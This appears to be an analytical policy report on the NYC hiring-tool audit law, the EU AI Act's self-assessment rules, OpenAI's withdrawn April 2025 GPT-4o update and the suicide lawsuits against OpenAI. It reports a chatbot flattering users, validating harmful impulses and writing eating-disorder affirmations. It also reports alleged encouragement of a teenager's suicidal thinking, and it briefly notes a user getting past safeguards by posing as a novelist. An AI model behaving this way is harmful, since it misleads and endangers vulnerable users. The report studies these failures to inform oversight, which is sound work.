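If a tool selects 60 of 200 women and 120 of 300 men, the selection rates are 30% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.75. This is below 0.8, the customary warning level under the four-fifths rule. Selecting four more women would bring the ratio to 0.8.

The auditor must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal problems that don't show up in the separate ratios, but some of the groups are tiny. In DCWP's worked example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids publishing unreliable numbers but means that nobody checks how the tool treats those groups.

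An impact ratio also doesn't show whether a gap is due to chance. In the example with 500 applicants, a gap of ten percentage points is about 2.3 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the tool had selected 6 of 20 women and 12 of 30 men, the ratio would still be 0.75, but chance could easily explain the gap. DCWP has set no standard for statistical significance.

A tool that passes most people can have a ratio near 1 even if it rejects one group much more often than another. If it passes 90% of women and 95% of men, the ratio is about 0.95, but it rejects women twice as often as men.

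For tools that give scores, auditors use a different calculation that can miss a large gap between groups. They find the median score of all applicants and compare the share of each group that scored above it. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 80 of them are men, it has selected 16% of the men and 4% of the women, which gives a ratio of 0.25.

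The law sets no passing score. DCWP says the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results", although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. Under Local Law 144, an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.25, has met its duties and can keep using the tool.

No one has to test whether the tool predicts job performance, either. Raji and colleagues criticised the same gap in audits of hiring software generally. One objection in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* was that auditors cannot judge bias without considering whether the scores are valid, and that ratios alone would give "oversimplified, inaccurate and misleading results". This flaw is serious because a tool could select equal shares of men and women, and so have a perfect ratio, while picking the best men and mediocre women. A low ratio can also have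 an innocent cause, such as a job requiring a licence that fewer people in one group hold.

Testing validity is harder than calculating a ratio, because an employer can follow up only on the people it hired. That is a reason to give employers time and a choice of methods, but it doesn't justify leaving validity out of the audit.

### What 155 investigators found

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied what they call the world's first law requiring bias audits of commercial algorithms. In October and November 2023, they had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed.

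The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both. Most employers in the sample came from a list of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to shops or warehouses. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

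Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing, and only some of them involve a violation, so these figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law.

| Why investigators might find nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It does not use a hiring tool of this kind | No |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Not if the decision is correct |
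| It does not know about the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| It has an audit but chose not to post it | Yes, if it is using a covered tool |
| It sends its notice by email or post | No, but it must still post the audit |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly |

The researchers call this situation "null compliance". An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, because only the employer knows what software it uses and how. Nobody can calculate what share of employers comply either, since nobody knows how many the law covers. The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Some of the 23 are surely right. One employer had posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that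 its software was not a covered tool.

Later counts have not solved the problem. Metaxa and co-authors (2025) collected every public audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 in all, and reported extensive difficulty finding them and extracting the data. DCWP keeps no central collection of audits.

### Why employers may prefer not to know or publish

The audits that employers did post looked very good. Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios in them, and only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8 for some group. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then decided not to post the results. One employer took down a published audit that contained two ratios below 0.8. It may have done so because it had stopped using the tool, but it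 did not answer the researchers' questions.

Selective publication could explain much of the difference. Suppose 100 employers have their tools audited and 40 get a bad result. If 90% of employers with good results publish them and 10% of those with bad results do, the public sees 54 good audits and four bad ones. About 93% of the published audits are good, compared with 60% of all audits.

Another possible explanation is pooling, which is lawful. Employers that use the same tool may share an audit based on their combined data, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. If one employer selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.6. If its data are pooled with those of nine employers of the same size that each select 40% of women and 40% of men, the ratio becomes 0.95. The 18 employers in the study had posted only 13 different reports, so some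 had posted the same one.

An employer has a financial reason to keep a bad audit result private, because a rejected applicant could use it as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. Local Law 144 does not protect employers from this use. Suppose an employer sees a 2% chance that the city will fine it the full $547,500 for not publishing, an expected cost of about $11,000. If publishing would raise the chance of a $5 million lawsuit by two percentage points, the expected cost of publishing is $100,000. Skipping the audit may seem even safer, since the employer then has no bad result that a court could order it to hand over.

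Avoiding an audit is risky, though. Discrimination is unlawful whether or not the employer has measured it, and applicants who sue may be able to get the hiring data and do the calculation themselves. An early audit also gives an employer a chance to fix or replace the tool. But avoiding the audit creates these legal risks only if a rejected applicant sues.

Employers have more reason to stay silent than the vendors who filled in the GovAI FactSheet did. Those vendors mostly risked losing a sale or a trade secret, while an employer that posts a low ratio may be giving evidence against itself. The city could reduce this problem by collecting all audits confidentially and publishing the results without employers' names. The public would learn how the tools perform, but applicants would no longer learn about the employer they were applying to.

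### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results.

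The 17 are potential violations, not companies, so they don't show that more than half of the 32 companies broke the law. The comparison is still damning because these companies were the easiest to check. All 32 had published an audit, and researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified them. The review did not cover employers that published nothing.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but its system for receiving them worked poorly. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, 75% of the calls never reached the right agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. DCWP also asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, so applicants lack the information they need to report an employer that ignores its duty to notify them.

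The small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers comply. A few months before the Comptroller's report, DCWP's commissioner had told the City Council that the agency had not received many. The commissioner also said, in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), that DCWP was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for this work. That is a fair criticism of the city government, which gave DCWP the job. But the city's technology office could have helped DCWP review the bias audits, and the Comptroller found that DCWP had hardly used it.

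DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it had focused on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, stricter reviews of bias audits and more help from technical experts. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. It also would not fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found, though it said it might review some.

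That refusal undermines many of the promised improvements. A better phone line, for example, helps only applicants who know that an employer used a tool. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the agency may do so and rarely does. DCWP could start by asking the city's largest employers which hiring tools they use and why they think the law does not apply.

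### What the agency has done in 2026

DCWP has since become more ambitious. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau when the FTC brought its cases against Evolv and Rite Aid. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the agency more money and staff, that it has a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are one of Levine's priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes a city AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

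All this makes stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 more likely, but it is not evidence that fines have begun. Most of the recent DCWP initiatives that WilmerHale describes concern consumer issues, such as hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions. The agency's web page for reporting violations of the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still said in August 2026 that the agency "will begin enforcement" in July 2023.

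### The same tool under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts most duties on the "provider", which for hiring software is usually the vendor. It classifies AI for certain uses, including employment decisions, as high-risk. But Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists four kinds of system that can qualify:

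- a system for a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by date
- one that improves work a person has already finished, such as the wording of a job offer
- one that looks for patterns in past decisions and does not replace or influence them without proper human review
- one that does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating a diploma

The vendor decides whether its own system qualifies, but a system that profiles people is always high-risk. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their performance at work. Software that scores applicants on how well they would do a job fits this definition, no matter how much weight a manager gives the score. The two laws can therefore treat the same software differently.

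| What the software does | Covered by Local Law 144? | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Converts résumés from PDF to text | No | Probably not |
| Scores applicants, and a manager gives the score the same weight as an interview | No | Yes, because it profiles them |
| Scores applicants, and the employer rejects everyone below a cut-off | Yes | Yes, because it profiles them |
| Searches a résumé database for people to invite | No | Probably, if it evaluates the people it finds |

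The EU's approach is better here because an authority can check what a product does more easily than how a manager reaches a decision. The Act also counts sales materials as evidence of a system's intended purpose, so a vendor can't describe its software as a harmless sorting aid in legal documents while advertising it as a way to find the best candidates.

A vendor that claims the exemption must write down its reasons before selling the system, show them to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed dropping the registration. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the Parliament and the member states refused and agreed only to simplify the form. The registration matters because the database will at least show which vendors have claimed an exemption, whereas a New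 York employer that considers itself exempt does not have to tell anyone.

If the tool is high-risk, the vendor must identify and address foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, for as long as the tool is in use. Unlike Local Law 144, the Act also covers accuracy and reliability. But it sets no minimum impact ratio, and the vendor must reduce the remaining risk only to a level that the vendor itself considers acceptable.

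Before selling the tool, the vendor must complete a conformity assessment to show that it has met the requirements. Vendors of hiring software do this assessment themselves. European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that, among the high-risk uses in the Act's own list, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors. So a vendor of hiring software may decide whether its product is high-risk and, if so, whether it meets the requirements. The EU is more lenient here than New York, which requires an independent auditor, although the employer or vendor can choose and pay that auditor and DCWP does not approve auditors.

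### The postponement

The high-risk rules for hiring tools were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, took effect on July 27 and postponed the rules by 16 months.

| Rule | Applies from | Effect on hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2, 2025 | Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons |
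| AI training for staff | February 2, 2025, weakened in July 2026 | Vendors and employers must support their staff's knowledge of AI but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level |
| Disclosure of chatbots | August 2, 2026 | Applicants must be able to tell that a chatbot is interviewing them |
| High-risk rules | December 2, 2027 | Vendors must manage risks, assess their own systems and register them |
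| High-risk rules for older systems meant for public authorities | August 2, 2030 | Even unchanged systems must comply |

Article 6 is among the postponed rules, so until December 2027 a vendor does not have to record or register its claim to be exempt. Data protection and discrimination law still apply.

The delay will last much longer for some products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market before December 2, 2027 only if the vendor substantially modifies it after that date. One earlier sale also exempts later copies of the same design, so a vendor could sell its first copy in November 2027 and keep selling the unchanged product to private employers for years without a conformity assessment. Retraining the model to reduce bias might count as a substantial modification, so the rule could discourage improvements. Most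 software companies update their products often, though, and will probably lose the exemption eventually.

An amendment in the Omnibus should make testing easier. A company needs to know applicants' ethnicity to calculate an impact ratio, and EU law treats ethnicity as sensitive data. The amendment lets more vendors and employers use such data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, subject to safeguards. It does not require them to look for bias.

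### Whether vendors should assess themselves

The main arguments for self-assessment are cost and a shortage of people who can do the work. European standards bodies have not finished the technical standards for high-risk AI, and member states were late in setting up their authorities. The Parliament and Council cited these delays as their reasons for the postponement and warned that keeping the old date would raise costs significantly. Without agreed standards, an outside assessor would have no clear benchmark. A compulsory €50,000 review could ruin a vendor with five customers, though it would be a minor expense for one with 1,000.

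Public review can also be poor. DCWP missed nearly all the potential problems that the Comptroller found, and an EU authority with the same lack of expertise might take a long time and still approve bad products. Outside auditors are not always reliable either. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution that found both companies and their auditors reporting false figures.

The strongest argument against self-assessment is that a company that wrongly exempts itself saves money immediately, while the harm falls on rejected applicants, who rarely find out. As New York shows, the public may learn very little when companies judge whether a law applies to them. The shortage of assessors is a good reason to let vendors test their own products for now, but it does little to justify letting them decide which products the law covers. Deciding that takes far less technical expertise if coverage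 depends on what the software does, as it does under the EU's profiling rule.

An authority could also use the EU's database to check, with little work, whether vendors claim exemptions correctly. It could pick 60 registered exemptions at random and examine the vendors' reasons. If it found no mistakes, the share of wrongly claimed exemptions in the database would probably be below 5%. To find vendors that never registered, it could ask a sample of large employers which hiring tools they use and look for those tools in the database.

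## OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Unlike New York employers, it did not have to decide whether a law covered its software. The company ran its own tests and released the update despite the doubts of some of its testers, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI later explained its decisions in enough detail for outsiders to follow most of the steps.

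### What happened in April

GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI updated its personality every few months. The April version was sycophantic. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* defines sycophancy as agreeing excessively with a user's point of view, even when that view is false or harmful. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one person pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT wrote them.

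| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| April 24 | Began releasing the update |
| April 25 | Completed the release |
| April 26–27 | Monitored early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong |
| Late on April 27 | Changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery |
| April 28 | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
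| April 29 | Published a short explanation |
| May 2 | Published a much longer one |

OpenAI acted quickly once it saw the problem. But it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had no warning that ChatGPT might treat them differently.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an outside critique, calls that account "paper thin". OpenAI's second explanation is far more informative, but it is still the company's own version of events, written within a week of the withdrawal.

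### The decision to launch

OpenAI describes four kinds of check before a release.

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat and personality, on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no failure |
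| Trial on a small share of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured flattery. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discourage it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Nobody had told the expert testers to look for flattery, and some of them worried more about the model's tone and style.

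OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few testers' impressions. It relied on the numbers and later called this "the wrong call". The choice was easier to defend at the time than it is now, since a company that held back every release that made a tester uneasy would release very little. But the update was not urgent, and OpenAI could probably have investigated within days by asking the testers what bothered them, writing a few hundred conversations in which the user was wrong or upset, and comparing how the old and new versions responded.

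A bad result on a flattery test might not have stopped the launch. OpenAI says it had used its tests for some other kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, more to track progress than to block a release. A flattery test would have made a difference only if OpenAI had treated a bad result as a reason to block the release, as it did with its safety tests.

### How training on approval rewards flattery

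To shape a chatbot's manner, OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

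A simple example shows how that can happen. Suppose training combines a score for quality, $Q$, with a score for how much users like the answer, $L$:

$$\text{reward} = (1-w)\,Q + w\,L$$

For example, a user might ask about a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for how much the user likes it, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the reward gives liking a weight of $w$ and quality a weight of $1 - w$, the candid answer earns $0.9 - 0.4w$ and the flattering one $0.6 + 0.3w$, so training switches from favouring candour to favouring flattery when $w$ rises above about 0.43.

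Suppose OpenAI is considering two changes that would each add 0.25 to $w$, starting from zero. With either change alone, the candid answer still scores higher, 0.80 to 0.68. With both, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70. A developer that tests each change separately will find nothing wrong. OpenAI reports a similar pattern: changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data had each looked beneficial, but may have made the model more flattering when combined. OpenAI presents this as an early assessment, and the numbers here are only illustrative.

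Ratings are still useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But like votes on Chatbot Arena, they can reward a wrong answer that users cannot check, or an answer that users want to hear but that will hurt them later. People also tend to rate an answer within moments of reading it, before they have acted on the advice.

Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford ran experiments, published in 2025, with more than 1,600 people. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated its answers as better and trusted it more.

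### Why the trial measured liking and missed harm

In an A/B test, such as OpenAI's trial on users, a company gives the new version to some people and the old one to others, then compares the two groups. With random assignment this is a strong design, and it produced Epic's best evidence for its sepsis alert. OpenAI's trial was weak in what it measured. OpenAI had made users' approval part of both the model's training and its evaluation, so successful flattery would count as an improvement.

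Serious harm would have been hard to detect in a small trial even if OpenAI had looked for it. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If a trial gave each version to 100,000 people for a week, about 150 in each group would show such signs. If the old version gave a dangerous answer to 2% of them and the new version to 4%, the expected counts would be three and six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But if each person rated one answer and approval rose from 70% to 71%, the increase would be nearly five standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

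To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling in dangerous answers, OpenAI would need about 800,000 users in each group and a way to review the relevant conversations. It could detect the same difference with about 1,100 test conversations for each version, written to resemble those of people in crisis. A targeted test therefore needs a much smaller sample and puts no users at risk, but it requires someone to anticipate the danger.

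### A small share of a very large number

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so OpenAI's figure of 0.15% represented about 1.2 million people a week. In April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, the same share would have been 750,000. If dangerous answers to those users had risen from 2% to 4%, as in the example, an extra 15,000 people a week would have received one. A fault that a tester would probably never find by chance can reach thousands of people within days.

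OpenAI's estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's suicidal thoughts. Roughly one American adult in 20 reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many users who already have such thoughts. Some of them may turn to a chatbot because they feel unable to talk to anyone else, and it may help them. To learn whether ChatGPT helps or harms these users, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not use it, or who used different versions.

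The 1.2 million figure is also uncertain because such conversations are rare. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged 0.05% of all users, a third of the 1.2 million would be mistakes. The method would also miss people who hide their intentions, for example by asking on behalf of a fictional character.

### Why OpenAI did not have to tell anyone

The FDA decides whether software is a medical device largely by what its maker intends it for. In 2024 it cleared Rejoyn, a prescription app for treating depression. A depressed person can discuss the same symptoms at length with ChatGPT, but OpenAI offers it as a general assistant that also writes code and plans meals. State licensing rules for therapists mainly govern people who practise therapy, so they do not fit ChatGPT either. Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND, who led a study of how chatbots answer questions about suicide, told Fortune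 (2025) that it is unclear whether chatbots provide "treatment or advice or companionship".

OpenAI did not have to show the update to any authority before the launch or report the problem afterwards. Its own safety framework concerned extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so it did not cover the problem either.

Intended use is a poor guide to what to regulate when a company knows that a million people a week bring the same serious problem to its product. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not treated as a primary focus. Lawmakers could impose a few duties, such as testing how the product responds to people in crisis, for uses that a developer knows are common, whether or not it advertises them. Requiring the FDA to approve every update to a general chatbot would make little sense, and a long review could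 also have delayed the withdrawal of the April GPT-4o update.

### The Raine lawsuit

On August 26, 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their claims in *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

Adam died on April 11, two weeks before OpenAI released the update it later withdrew, so that update cannot have contributed to his death. He had used earlier versions of GPT-4o. In his last weeks, he was probably using the version that OpenAI restored on April 28 and described as more balanced.

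The parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, as Fortune (2025) reported. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they say OpenAI could have cut off such conversations with the technology it already used to block requests for copyrighted material.

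OpenAI replied in court that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that the chatbot had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. OpenAI also said that he had got around its safeguards by claiming to be developing a character, and that he had broken its terms of use. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company added that the parents had quoted selectively from his chats. Metz reported for Bloomberg that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

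No court has decided which account is right. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts matter to the question of cause, but a product can also make an existing danger worse. The 100 referrals show that a safeguard often worked as designed, but they don't show what ChatGPT wrote in the rest of the conversations. OpenAI's point about the fictional character raises a real difficulty, because novelists do ask such questions and a chatbot can't check who is asking. Its argument about the terms of use is much weaker, because a safeguard for suicidal teenagers cannot depend on their obeying a contract.

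### Other lawsuits

A California court combined the Raine case with others in February 2026. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve cases at that point. By December 1 there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If the judge agrees, the families will lose their claims of strict product liability, under which a company can owe damages for a dangerous defect even if it was careful. They could still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. OpenAI's account of the April release could help them prove this. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed in a similar case against Character.AI, a maker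 of companion chatbots, but the companies settled in early 2026, so that case will not produce a verdict.

One of the newer California cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and did not end the conversation when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts. If a court finds this true, it will mean serious failures continued a year after OpenAI promised to improve its release process.

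Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, which resembles the FTC's approach to Evolv's scanners. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged. The April episode offers mixed support for that claim, since OpenAI rewarded the model for pleasing users but also withdrew a version that users in the trial had liked.

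### New rules for companion chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, especially for children and teenagers. The orders contain no findings against the companies, because the FTC can demand such information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC took almost four years to publish a report from a similar study of social media, and at that pace its chatbot report would appear in 2029.

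California went further with SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect on January 1, 2026. It has four main requirements.

- The operator must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise.
- It must have a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, which includes referring users to crisis services.
- If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.
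- From July 2027, it must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often it referred users to crisis services.

People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, but not those used only for purposes such as customer service. A general assistant like ChatGPT is probably covered, though a company could dispute this.

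The yearly reports will be hard to interpret. A higher number of referrals could mean that a chatbot detects more crises, that more users are in crisis, or that it shows a hotline number to more people who don't need one. The figure also leaves out the most important cases, in which the chatbot should have referred someone but did not.

### A system for reporting harm

Drug companies, carmakers and airlines have to report certain injuries and failures to a public authority. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system for AI, based on 11 US reporting systems and studies of how well such systems work. It argues that many dangers appear only after release and that regulators know much less about them than developers do.

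| Question | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Who reports? | The main AI developers would have to; companies that build on their models, and ordinary users, could do so voluntarily |
| What counts as an event? | At first, only grave ones, such as safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour by a model and security breaches |
| Who investigates? | Existing agencies, such as the FDA for medical uses and the car safety regulator for vehicles, with reports collected centrally |
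| Who can see the reports? | Other agencies, and the public in anonymised form |

Starting with a short list of grave events that must be reported keeps trivial reports from overwhelming an agency. But the list might not have covered the April update, since OpenAI had no confirmed injury to report when it withdrew the model. California's reporting law for the largest AI developers has the same gap because it mainly concerns catastrophic risks. A reporting duty would cover more incidents if it included withdrawals of models for safety reasons, which are easy to define and rare enough that reporting them would not burden anyone.

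The proposal is weakest on who would investigate a case like this. The FDA would investigate an AI failure in a medical device, but no agency has special responsibility for what a general chatbot tells a distressed person. The FTC may be the closest, although its staff are mainly lawyers and economists. Gailmard and colleagues suggest that universities could help, as they have with drug safety and cybersecurity.

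Companies may under-report because a report can lead to lawsuits, an investigation or bad publicity, or help competitors. They may also fail to recognise an event, especially if the harm happens after the user closes the app. As with New York's bias audits, a duty to disclose gives them a reason not to look closely.

To counter this, Gailmard and colleagues suggest protecting companies from punishment if they report promptly and openly and did not cause the harm through deliberate misconduct. They base this on a NASA system under which pilots who report safety problems can avoid licence suspension. The comparison is imperfect because an AI company, unlike a pilot aboard an aircraft, does not share the danger its mistakes create for others. Broad protection could also deprive injured people of compensation. A narrower rule could keep the report itself out of court while still letting families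 obtain the underlying records and sue.

An agency also needs usage figures to interpret reports. If one chatbot has 900 million weekly users and 900 reports, and another has 10 million users and 100 reports, the second has ten times as many reports per user. An agency that saw only the totals would start by investigating the first.

A reporting system would not have ended the April episode sooner, because OpenAI noticed the flattery within two days. It would be more useful for slower harms like those alleged in the lawsuits, because a company may see each case as an isolated tragedy until someone compiles the reports.

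### What OpenAI changed

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised several changes to how it releases models.

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, can block a launch even if the evidence is only testers' impressions and the user trial looks good.
- Tests for sycophancy are part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
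- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and describes their known limitations.

These changes address the causes that OpenAI identified, but they are voluntary, and OpenAI still decides whether a tester's doubt is serious enough to stop a release. OpenAI also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that people come to regret, but not with users who stay happy because they have become dependent on the chatbot.

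After the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI added parental controls that can alert parents if a teenager seems to be in distress. It also acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, which match the alleged failures much better than single-question tests do.

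The evidence that flattery has fallen comes mainly from OpenAI. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said flattering answers had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on a test designed to provoke them. An early measurement on real conversations showed a drop of about 70% compared with GPT-4o. That October, it reported that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The improvement is large, but OpenAI wrote and scored the tests. The remaining 9% also cannot be applied to the 1.2 million people a week, because OpenAI chose unusually hard cases.

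When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users complained that the new model was cold. The company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days and kept it available until February 2026. A developer that makes its chatbot less flattering can therefore lose customers, and if it relies on customer ratings, the improvement will look like a decline.

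## GPT-6.1 Astra and the release rules of frontier AI companies

OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update that flattered users only after releasing it, but in September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before the planned October launch. It did so because the model did badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. No authority had to approve the launch. OpenAI applied its own rules, as do the other frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models.

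### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a document in which a company says which abilities would make a model dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five parts.

1. *A listed danger.* OpenAI tracks three: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each could cause "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
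2. *A test.* Staff measure what a model can do in each area, both during development and before release.
3. *A threshold.* A model with "High" capability makes a known route to severe harm much easier. One with "Critical" capability opens a new route. In cybersecurity, for example, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.
4. *Safeguards.* A High model needs them before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified what those safeguards must be.
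5. *A decision.* The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, makes a recommendation. Its advice goes to the company's top leadership "for final decisions", as OpenAI put it, and a committee of the board oversees them.

OpenAI lists a danger only if the company can measure it and the harm would be immediate or irreversible. This keeps the list short but excludes slow harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

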